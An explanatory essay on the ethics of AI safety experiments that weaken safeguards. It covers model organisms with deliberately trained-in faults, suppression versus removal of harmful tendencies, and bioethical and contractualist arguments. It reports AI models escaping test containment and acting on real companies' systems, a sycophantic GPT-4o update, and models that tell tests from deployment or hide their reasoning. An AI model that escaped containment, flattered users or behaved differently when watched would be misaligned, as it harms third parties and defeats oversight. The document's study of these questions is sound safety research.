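# The ethics of AI safety experiments that raise the near-term risk of harmful outputs

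## Experiments that lower an AI system's safeguards to learn about safety

In a safeguard-lowering experiment, researchers deliberately weaken an AI model's safeguards, or train the model to misbehave, to learn about safety. The most debated experiments test whether training a model not to show a harmful behaviour removes the tendency behind it or only hides it. It is hard to tell which has happened when the model behaves well with all its safeguards in place. Finding out can expose users and other people to harm now, but the knowledge may protect many more people later.

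### How a chat model is built

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until the model can predict text drawn from across the internet. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main post-training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward often comes from human ratings, though some developers have another AI model do part of the rating.

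Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful behaviour. Its most familiar result is that the model refuses to give help that would advance a harmful goal, which *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) calls a core safety behaviour. Refusals come from the model's weights, while an output filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that checks the model's output and blocks harmful material before it reaches the user.

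Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for clues to how the model reached its answer. However, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may omit, shape or hide this reasoning. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model is then an agent, and its outputs include actions as well as text.

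Researchers can lower these safeguards one at a time. In the tests that the AI company Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. A helpful-only model, which its developers train to comply with every request, lacks the safety training too. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives the main reason for building one, which is that researchers can't measure how much dangerous help a model could provide if it refuses questions about biological weapons or hacking.

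### Suppressing a behaviour and removing a tendency

A suppression-based approach is any training, filtering or prompting that stops a model from showing an unwanted behaviour, whether or not it removes the underlying tendency. "Tendency" here means only that the model would produce the behaviour under some conditions, not that it wishes or intends to.

Suppose a chat model sometimes tells users to stop taking prescribed medicine. Its developer trains it on thousands of conversations in which the right answer is to ask a doctor, and the model stops giving the bad advice in tests. This result has two possible explanations. Training may have changed whatever in the weights produced the advice. Or the model may still be able to produce it, but has learned to answer differently in conversations that resemble the training examples. In the second case, the bad advice can return when a user phrases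 the question in a way nobody foresaw, or when the developer trains the model further for some other purpose.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites Jain and colleagues, who argued that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. The survey contrasts such fine-tuning with filtering the pre-training data so that the model never acquires the capability. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, filtering seems to work less well against simple behaviours, such as offensive text, than against complex ones, such as help with weapons. Developers also cannot be sure of finding every harmful passage in such a large dataset, and some knowledge, such as how to write software, has both good and bad uses.

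So developers still rely on suppression, and therefore on a long-term safety hypothesis, which is a claim about how a safety method will perform in later systems that are more capable or more widely used. Whether suppression usually hides a tendency or removes it is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the training method.

### An experiment with three arms

To test the hypothesis, a developer could make three copies of one base model. Copy A gets standard safety training. Copy B gets less, say a tenth of the usual examples. The developer deliberately teaches copy C to recommend stopping medication whenever a user mentions living alone, then gives it the same safety training as copy A. The developer counts harmful answers from all three copies, trains each further on unrelated material, and counts again.

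A low count in arm A alone could mean that safety training removed the tendency, that it hid the tendency, or that the base model never had it. Arm B provides a comparison. In an invented example, arm A gives 10 harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations and arm B gives 80, so the extra safety training in arm A prevents 70. After the further training, arm A gives 70 and arm B gives 85. The gap has shrunk from 70 to 15, so nearly four-fifths of the protection is gone, although nothing in the new material taught bad medical advice. Most likely, the tendency was there all along. If arm A had stayed near 10, removal would be more plausible, though a deeper kind of suppression could look the same.

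Arm C shows whether the developer's tests would catch a hidden fault, because the researchers put a known one in the model. In arms A and B, nobody knows for certain what tendencies the model has. If the arm C model passes the standard tests and then gives the bad advice to the first user who mentions living alone, the tests missed the fault.

Researchers call a model like arm C a model organism. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the practice to mouse studies, in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory so that they can study it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built a real one from GPT-OSS-20B, a model with downloadable weights. They trained it to cheat on multiple-choice questions, using 2,000 examples, four-fifths of which carried a planted hint at a wrong answer. One such hint was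 a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed the wrong option. They then measured how often a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one:

| Stage | Rate of following the hint |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
| After training in the fault | 70.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples | 5.9% |
| After the team's own suppression method instead | 2.0% |

The fault exaggerated a weakness the original model already had. To see whether the cheating would come back, the team trained the repaired models further, in one branch on the data that had caused the fault and in another on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The unrelated data is a better test of whether the repair had only hidden the fault, because a model retrained on the faulty data may learn the fault again.

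A fault that researchers install in a model may differ from one that arises by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results (findings about a model's inner workings) depend strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to train the organism. The forum post *Three types of model organism* separates organisms by purpose. Some show how a failure could emerge from realistic training, some recreate a feared system as closely as possible, and some, like arm C, test a safety method against the hardest problem the researchers can devise. Researchers who build the third type hope that a method that defeats an entrenched, deliberate fault will also defeat a natural one. A commenter called this bad security thinking and argued that an organism can show that a failure exists but never that it doesn't. If the commenter is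 right, a bad result in arm C should be treated as stronger evidence than a good one.

Arms B and C produce more harmful answers than arm A while the experiment lasts. In arm B, those extra answers are the measurement, and their number depends on how researchers build the arm. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some base models given instruction training only on mathematics still often refused harmful requests, so a model with little safety training is not necessarily reckless. Training a model outright to comply can cause harm beyond the behaviour that researchers set out to study. In the same paper, one helpful-only model, Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to general questions, and most of the helpful-only models endorsed users' delusions.

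Arm C is dangerous before its safety training, when the fault is fully active. Afterwards, it is dangerous to the extent that the training fails to suppress the fault, which the researchers cannot know in advance because the experiment is meant to measure it.

### Who is exposed

A harmful output hurts someone only when it reaches a person or a computer system. The same three arms can therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on where researchers run them. Four grades of exposure cover most cases. In the table, "containment" means the technical and organisational barriers that keep a model under study from affecting the outside world.

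| Grade | Setting | Main protection for outsiders | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed laboratory model | The model answers test questions and has no tools, network or public users | Isolation, and control of the model's files | Staff |
| 2. Contained test | The model acts in a simulated environment with safeguards off | Containment | Staff; third parties if containment fails |
| 3. Agent on the live internet | The model can reach real websites and systems | The model's remaining training, its instructions and any monitoring | Staff and third parties |
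| 4. Product in public use | Ordinary people use the altered model | Whatever safeguards the experiment leaves on | Users, third parties and staff |

Publishing a grade 1 experiment can still leak dangerous information. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge inside safety-trained models, recommends access controls, logging and institutional review for hazardous models. An older worry is that the faulty model might itself do damage. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by Anthropic researchers making the case for this kind of work, conceded that it means building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", but argued that models at the time could not cause significant harm and that the risk was small so long as nobody released them. The claim about what models could do is now out of date, because in 2026 models not built as model organisms broke into real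 companies' systems during tests.

Those break-ins began as grade 2 tests. Anthropic runs such tests without its release safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, but says this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." OpenAI (2026) also relied on isolation when it tested models with reduced refusals and no production classifiers, and the models escaped. Developers can also add a barrier inside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

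At grade 3, the connection to the outside world is intentional. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary work can also connect models to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

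A grade 4 experiment would test the three arms on the public. At the invented rates above, sending 10,000 conversations to arm B instead of arm A would produce 700 more harmful answers. The true figure would probably be lower, because test questions are harder than everyday ones. But some of the people reading those answers would be ill and might follow them.

Researchers have a reason to accept more exposure: it makes experiments more realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. A sealed experiment may therefore miss the behaviour that matters, so the dispute does not end with everyone agreeing to stay at grade 1.

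Users are the most obvious people at risk, because they may act on false or dangerous advice, usually without knowing that the model has been altered. Third parties, such as a company whose server an agent enters or the relative of a user who takes bad advice, have had no chance to consent. Staff are exposed even when the model never leaves the laboratory, because someone often has to read what it writes. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teaming, the practice of drawing harmful outputs from models, can damage testers' mental health, and treats this as a workplace safety problem. For *DANGERLENS*, two annotators read requests involving violence, self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate, after an ethics review and with their informed consent. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the models themselves have interests that count morally.

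### Permitted, required, and who may decide

People arguing about these experiments often conflate several questions, including whether a test is permitted and whether it is required. A test is permitted if researchers would do no wrong by running it, and required if a developer able to run it would do wrong by not running it. Any required test must also be permitted, but many permitted tests are optional.

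Neither answer settles who may decide whether to run the experiment. A company's scientists might correctly judge the risk of putting arm B into a public product and still have no authority to accept that risk for users who have never heard of the experiment. Self-interest is another problem. *A testable framework for AI alignment*, which proposes experiments on models first trained to pursue harmful goals, notes that investigators have a stake in their hypothesis succeeding and recommends review by people outside the project.

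The answers can also differ by grade. Someone might think that a sealed version of arm C is required, a contained version is permitted if the barriers are good, and a public version is forbidden.

The dispute has three main positions. Supporters of a duty to test argue that developers ought to run these experiments because misplaced trust in a safety method could later harm far more people than the experiment would harm now. Opponents argue that a possible benefit to people later does not offset harm to people today, especially people who never agreed to bear it. Others take a middle position and would permit an experiment if it meets the conditions that research ethics sets for studies that put people at risk. These conditions include independent review and sufficient social value, which is the worth to society of the knowledge the study is likely to produce.

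## The case that such tests are a duty

Supporters of a duty to test give four independent arguments. They appeal to the risk that developers already impose on users, the size of the harm that a failed safety method could cause, a research duty that bioethicists have debated for two decades, and the growing danger of experimenting on more capable models. Some of these arguments support only sealed or low-risk tests.

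### The public already relies on the method

More than a billion people use AI systems whose good behaviour depends largely on suppression. Developers check how these systems behave before release, but they know much less about whether the good behaviour will last. According to the argument from reliance, a developer that releases such a system exposes its users to a risk of unknown size. Users cannot meaningfully agree to that risk, because nobody can tell them how large it is. Only the developer has the model and the data needed to measure it. Declining to measure the risk makes imposing it worse, so the developer owes its users a test.

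The main moral claim in this argument comes from the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who wrote about experiments by technology companies. In 2014 Facebook angered the public by publishing a study in which it had changed how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. Some earlier observational studies had suggested that friends' cheerful posts in the site's News Feed made people feel worse about their own lives, while others had suggested that gloomy posts were harmful. Meyer argued in her *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) that a company with credible but conflicting evidence that its product harms users would shirk its responsibility if it ignored the question.

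An A/B test randomly gives some people version A and others version B, then compares the results. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, called such testing "sometimes morally obligatory" and used the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding it more suspicious than giving everyone A untested. One of her examples is an employer who suspects that workers would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their peers save. Meyer argues that if it is acceptable to send the letter to everyone on a hunch, or to no one, then it should also be acceptable to send it to a random half of the staff to see whether it works. In slides from a later talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argued more generally that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems, businesses and schools, often have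 an ethical obligation to experiment because they "control the means of randomization".

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people really judge this way. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections from catheters. The average rating was 3.93 when the director had a safety checklist printed on the back of every doctor's badge, and 4.35 when the director put the checklist on posters. It was 2.74 when the director ran an experiment that assigned patients at random to the badge or the poster.

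The team then tried seven scenarios outside medical treatment. The table gives the percentage of participants who rated each decision inappropriate.

| Scenario | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 |
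| Poverty alleviation | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

The experiment scored significantly worse than the policies in every scenario except basic income. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and healthcare providers reacted to the medical scenarios much as the public did. Dislike of chance explained only part of the effect. In one version, patients at a walk-in clinic received drug A or drug B depending on which doctor was free, so chance decided their treatment even without an experiment. The effect shrank by about 30% in one sample and was much weaker in another.

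Participants' explanations were inconsistent. In the four studies whose comments the researchers coded, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy for everyone. About a quarter of the experiment group objected to experimenting on people, in phrases such as "playing with lives". Only one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although the policy involved the same uncertainty.

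Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the finding, arguing that the statistical analysis was wrong and that correcting it removed the effect in the seven scenarios they checked. On their account, people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two arms. The table shows why the choice of comparison matters. In the teacher scenario, almost as many people objected to policy B as to the experiment, while in the retirement scenario the experiment drew nearly twice as many objections as either policy. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, defended the original view. In 2023, Mazar and colleagues called the effect "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical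 phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's team had reproduced the effect when it repeated the original study, and had failed to find it only in studies that changed the scenarios. The effect is probably real in the hospital case, but nobody has settled how far it extends.

The ethical argument does not depend much on the answer. A widespread bias against experiments would explain why some people object to them but would not show that any particular objection is wrong. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that people can reasonably demand consent before anyone imposes an untested practice on them.

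### The GPT-4o update as an unplanned trial

An ordinary product update can expose people in the way the reliance argument describes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of sound answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

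In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

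OpenAI had in effect run a trial on the public by releasing a model with unknown effects, watching what happened and then withdrawing it. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Its account describes internal safety checks and expert testing but no ethics review. If researchers had proposed the same exposure as a study of how flattery affects people in distress, a review board would have asked about consent and when the study would stop.

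The case also shows that running a test is not enough. OpenAI had already tried the update in a small A/B test, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. But the test measured approval and usage, which are poor measures of a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for this tendency, known as sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well. A duty to test would therefore have to include measuring the relevant fault and acting on the result.

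### Where the reliance argument stops

The best objection comes from Meyer's own conditions. Meyer defends low-risk tests whose subjects belong to the group that could benefit from the results. Meyer and colleagues add that neither option should be known to be worse. Arm B of the three-arm experiment has reduced safety training, so releasing it in a public product would break that condition. The argument would allow a public comparison of two safety methods if the developer could responsibly release either one. It also supports comparing arms A and B in a sealed laboratory, where the weaker version reaches no users.

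Meyer also points out that people can sometimes stop A instead of testing it or leaving it untested. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, it should end the practice rather than measure how well it worked. Regulators require small trials of new drugs before general release. An opponent of safeguard-lowering experiments can therefore agree that developers rely too heavily on suppression and conclude that they should delay or restrict their products. To reach a duty to test, supporters must add that the products will stay in use whatever the critics say. That prediction is fair, but whether the products stay in use is partly the developers' choice, and a developer cannot easily justify exposing people to further risk by citing its own refusal to stop.

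### A small chance of preventing a large loss

According to the argument from stakes, a developer ought to run a test if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it causes. The argument depends on the assumptions that a suppression-based method might fail in later systems, that the failure could hurt very many people, and that a test now could reveal the problem in time.

The benefit is the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in later decisions that a test result brings. A simple version multiplies five quantities:

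V = p × s × c × r × L

- p is the probability that the safety method will fail later.
- s is the probability that the test detects the problem, if there is one.
- c is the probability that the result changes what developers do.
- r is the share of the loss that the change averts.
- L is the loss if the method fails and nobody has acted.

If p is 0.1, s is 0.5, c is 0.3 and r is 0.2, then V is 0.003 L, or 0.3% of the possible loss. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The test is worth running if V is greater than H + F, where H is the expected harm of the test and F is the expected loss from false alarms.

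If the possible loss is serious harm to 100,000 people, V equals preventing serious harm to 300. A test expected to harm 10 people, with false alarms as bad as harm to another 40, would pass easily. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving all four fractions reduces V to about 19, so the same test would fail, while doubling them raises V to 4,800.

False alarms can easily outnumber true ones. If p is 0.1, the method is sound 90% of the time. If the test wrongly flags a sound method 10% of the time, the probability of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, while the probability of a true alarm is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Nearly two in three alarms would be false, and a developer that acted on a false alarm might abandon safety training that worked.

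The value of c depends on the organisation as much as on the science. OpenAI's expert testers warned about GPT-4o, and the company overruled them. If a developer will release its model whatever the test shows, c is zero. The test then has no value under this formula and cannot justify harming anyone. A developer that relies on the stakes argument should therefore decide beforehand which results would change its plans.

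The formula counts only the benefit of finding a real fault, but a reassuring result can also help by showing that developers need fewer expensive precautions. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues that its research programme makes people safer either way: if researchers struggle to produce dangerous failures, the problem is easier than they feared, and if they succeed easily, they have a warning and something to test remedies on. The first half of this argument is weaker, because researchers who struggle to produce a failure might have succeeded with a different method.

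Some philosophers would give less weight to L because the loss lies in the future. Iain Brassington, a critic of the duty to do medical research, wrote that "the future always comes at a discount". Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, answered that if a child will drown tomorrow unless you fence your swimming pool, you have a duty to build the fence today. They think present rescues seem more urgent mainly because future ones may turn out to be unnecessary or may not work. The formula already includes that uncertainty in its probabilities, so a further discount for delay would count it twice.

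A more serious difficulty is that a large enough L seems to justify anything. If L is the death of all eight billion people, V is 24 million lives, and almost any experiment on the public would pass. However, a test on a very capable model might itself cause a catastrophe. If the probability that it causes a loss of size L is greater than 0.003, the expected harm exceeds V however large L is, because both are proportional to L. When the stakes are this high, the decision therefore depends on which of two small probabilities is larger, and researchers have little evidence about either.

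### The duty to do research in bioethics

In *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005), the bioethicist John Harris gives two reasons for thinking that people have a duty to support medical research and sometimes to take part in it. The first is that someone who could prevent serious harm without undue burden, and does not, shares responsibility for that harm, and medical research prevents a great deal of it. The second is fairness. Almost everyone born in a rich country has benefited from past research, for example through vaccines, so people who accept the benefits and refuse to contribute are free riders. Harris compares taking part in research to jury service, which also inconveniences the few people who are called and benefits everyone.

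Harris also criticised the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people. The 2000 version stated that the well-being of research subjects should take precedence over the interests of science and society. Harris replied that becoming a research subject does not give anyone a stronger moral claim than other people have. In his view, the choice is between two groups of vulnerable individuals, those in the study and those its results could save. Supporters of AI safety experiments can make the same reply to critics who think only of present users.

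Yet Harris's rule is narrow. It makes research mandatory when the objective is very important, the risks are small, and the subjects are fully informed and consent. He thought compulsion could be justified in principle, but he preferred voluntary participation and said that conscripting people into a study with significant risks would almost certainly be unfair. He added that the duty to take part "is not a duty to enable industry to profit", and that the benefits of research must be shared. The rule would not support a company that secretly gave some of its users a less safe chatbot.

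Harris's critics think his arguments fall short even for medical research. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* accepts that people should help others and repay past sacrifices, but argues that they may choose when and how, so nobody has to choose research. In *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, Brassington disputed the appeals to fairness and rescue, objecting partly that people already pay for research through taxes and insurance. Chan and Harris replied that someone who pays 50p towards a £10 ride has still not paid a fair share, and that beach-goers who have paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* instead argues that because nobody knows what care they will need, everyone would have reason to agree to a system in which people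 take part.

The objection that people may choose how to do good applies more strongly to individuals than to AI developers. A private citizen can reasonably volunteer for a food bank instead of a vaccine trial, but a company whose product may be dangerous cannot make up for not examining it by doing good elsewhere.

A later proposal is a closer match because it puts the duty on institutions. A learning health care system collects evidence from routine care and uses it to improve that care. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue that the conventional line between research and treatment protects patients from harmless studies but not from untested treatments. Their example is a programme that saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections in intensive care. Research ethics concerns almost stopped its expansion, while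 few people protested about the roughly 30,000 Americans who die unnecessarily of such infections each year.

Faden and colleagues' framework lists seven obligations. One requires clinicians, hospitals, insurers and others who run or pay for health care to keep learning how to improve it, because they have access to care and information that nobody else has. AI developers are in a similar position, since they control the models and the records of how people use them. Another obligation requires patients to contribute to learning that adds little risk, such as a review of anonymised medical records. Under the framework, patients have no duty to join a randomised trial of a new device.

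The framework draws that line by comparing what patients can expect with and without the learning activity. Robert Steel later argued that the patients' duty should go further. Faden and Kass (2022), in *Learning Health Care and the Obligation to Participate in Research*, answered that the important question is how much risk and burden an activity adds to ordinary care, though its effect on choices patients care about also matters. By this standard, a chatbot user might have some duty to let a developer study anonymised conversations, but would have no duty to accept the extra harmful answers from arm B.

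Even within medicine, some specialists worried that the framework would exempt too many studies from informed consent and independent review, as the Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) reports. Patients usually benefit from improvements in the system that treats them, and their doctors have a professional duty to look after them, which further weakens the comparison with AI. A company whose server an AI agent breaks into may have no relationship with the developer.

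### Testing while models are weak

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* also argues that building models with known faults is least dangerous while models are weak, and that early results leave the most time to find remedies. The post concludes that researchers should do this work "early and often".

One of the post's proposed experiments tests suppression directly. In every training conversation, researchers would instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, but would reward it only for helpful and harmless answers. They would label these conversations as training and let the model reason in a private scratchpad that the reward system never sees. After training, they would change the label to deployment and see whether the hostile behaviour appeared. If training removed the behaviour from every model built this way, that would be evidence that the same failure is unlikely in practice.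 The post treats this result as unlikely. Later versions of the experiment would give the model less help, since a failure that appears in ordinary training is more worrying than one that researchers have to induce.

The post also argues that governments and companies may one day need to accept costly measures, such as a pause in building larger models, and that they are more likely to do so if the evidence convinces nearly every expert. It compares this to the scientific consensus on damage to the ozone layer, which made an international treaty easier to reach.

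The writers raised several objections to their own plan. Models might be too weak to show some of the failures, in which case researchers could study trends across models of different sizes and have experiments ready for the next generation. Models were probably not deceptive yet, but the writers thought there was little evidence either way. If models were already skilled deceivers, they might defeat the tests, although less skilled deceivers would probably appear first. A fault that researchers install deliberately might also work differently from one that arises naturally, so researchers should produce the same fault in many ways. The writers thought these replies were good enough for now and said people should reconsider the objections once the research had progressed.

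The most important objection was that the model organisms themselves might be dangerous. The writers argued that models were too weak to do serious harm, since the best models of 2023 still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. Researchers would only fine-tune existing models, which was unlikely to make them much more capable. An unreleased model could do damage only by influencing the staff, breaking out of its data centre or doing something equally drastic.

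The break-ins of 2026 made the claim about weakness outdated, which also makes the other two points less convincing. Fine-tuning may still add little capability, but that is less reassuring if the original model can already cause harm. Keeping a model private protects outsiders only if the containment works. The 2023 assurance remains much more plausible for small models without tools or network access, such as the 20-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained to cheat, though results from a small model may not apply to a large one.

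The reasoning about timing is also flawed. As long as models keep improving, an experiment will be safer this year than next year. That was true in 2023, is true in 2026, and may be true in 2029, when the experiment could be far more dangerous than it is now. The argument gives researchers a reason not to wait, but it does not establish whether the present risk is acceptable. Virologists have faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties in order to study them.

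### From a duty to find out to a duty to lower safeguards

If these arguments succeed, developers have a duty to find out whether their safety methods will last. That duty extends to lowering the safeguards on a public product only if developers couldn't learn nearly as much from a less harmful method. A developer could run all three arms in a sealed laboratory, or compare two complete safety methods among volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model and give feedback before its release.

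The value-of-information formula should reflect these alternatives. If a sealed test has a 0.4 chance of detecting the problem and a public one has a 0.5 chance, the formula should count only the extra 0.1 for the public test. With the other inputs unchanged, the public test's value falls from 0.003 L to 0.0006 L, while the harm to users stays the same. The case for a public experiment therefore depends heavily on how likely safer tests are to detect the problem.

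The duty to test falls first on developers, because they create the risk and control what is needed to measure it. The duty may also be partly collective. Chan and Harris argue that one person's rescue of a drowning swimmer can discharge everyone's obligation, provided that the same people do not always do the rescuing. Similarly, one developer's published experiment could save others from repeating it, if the result applies to their models. If a developer keeps its results secret, its competitors still have the duty to test. A developer that uses others' research without ever doing any is a free rider.

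Users have at most a small share of the duty. On Faden and colleagues' account, they might owe the use of their anonymised records. Harris would ask more of them, but only with their informed consent. Neither account gives people who have never used the product a reason to accept added risk from it.

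## The case that present harm is not offset by possible later benefit

People who have never used a developer's product have the clearest complaint against an experiment that lowers safeguards, because it can harm them without benefiting them. Opponents start from such complaints and add that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, that the later benefit is speculative, and that developers are badly placed to estimate it. These arguments apply to experiments that reach the public, whether by design or because containment fails, but have little force against a sealed laboratory test.

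### Complaints that nobody may add together

The argument from stakes compares the total harm a test causes with the total it prevents. Many philosophers object that no person experiences either total. If one user ends up in hospital so that other people avoid harm years later, that user gets no benefit in return.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, around this kind of objection. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, for example because it would burden them, so the strongest individual complaint decides the matter. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann, however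 many headaches there are. The test is whether people could reasonably reject a principle, not whether they have agreed to it, so a contractualist can permit some risks without anyone's consent.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante ("beforehand") contractualists look at each person's prospects, so a small risk of death gives someone only a small complaint. Ex post ("afterwards") contractualists give full weight to the complaint of whoever will predictably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who that will be.

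Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended the ex ante view with a case that Rüger retells. Doctors must choose between two vaccines for a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected value for each child is 8 with vaccine 1 and 9.99 with vaccine 2, so the doctors could justify vaccine 2 to every child. An ex post contractualist would choose vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

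### A million users at one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a developer gives arm B, the model with reduced safety training, to a million users. Each faces an extra one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, such as a hospital stay after bad medical advice. The expected number of victims is one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63%.

Whether the users could reasonably object depends on what the risk achieves. The table compares four invented possibilities, taking the later benefits as certain.

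| Benefit of the experiment | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the result changes no decision | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| A more convenient product for the same users | Acceptable if the convenience is worth the risk to each user | Unacceptable without compensation |
| The same users' later risk of similar harm falls by three in a million | Acceptable | Acceptable: three later victims against one now |
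| A billion other people's later risk of similar harm falls by one in 100 million | Unacceptable | Acceptable: ten later victims against one now |

In the bottom row, each present user's complaint is 100 times stronger than that of any later beneficiary, so an ex ante contractualist rejects an experiment that would harm one person and spare ten. Ex post contractualists can accept it if they let the number of people harmed break ties between harms of similar weight. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends such tie-breakers with the example of ambulances that ignore traffic rules. If speeding ambulances would kill one person and ambulances that followed the rules would let two patients die, each potential victim has an equally strong complaint, and the second patient's life breaks the tie in favor of speeding.

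The ex post verdict changes for real experiments because their benefits are uncertain. Under the illustrative figures in the argument from stakes, a test has a 1.5% chance of averting any later harm, and would spare 20,000 people if it did. It spares 300 people on average, but in 98.5% of cases it spares nobody. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when somebody will almost certainly suffer it, and allows a discount for harms less likely than that. A test that would harm ten users in expectation is almost certain to hurt someone, so that person's complaint counts in full, while later people's complaints are discounted because the test is unlikely to help any of them. Opponents of a speculative public experiment therefore have their strongest argument in the ex post view.

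However, the threshold has two problems. Endörfer also describes a harm as foreseeable when each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n, but for a million users that gives only a 63% chance that anyone is harmed. A developer could split those users into 100 trials of 10,000, so that each trial had only a 1% chance of harming anyone while the overall risk stayed the same.

A different weakness of the ex ante view is that it seems to favor developers who don't find out which users are at risk. Suppose that all the risk in arm B falls on 1,000 severely depressed users, each of whom faces a one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm. If the developer doesn't know who they are, it can tell every user that the risk is one in a million. If it checks its records and identifies them, their complaint becomes a thousand times stronger.

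Rüger's main objection to Frick is a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones and disfigure their occupants, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so following Frick's view means letting Zeta die. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

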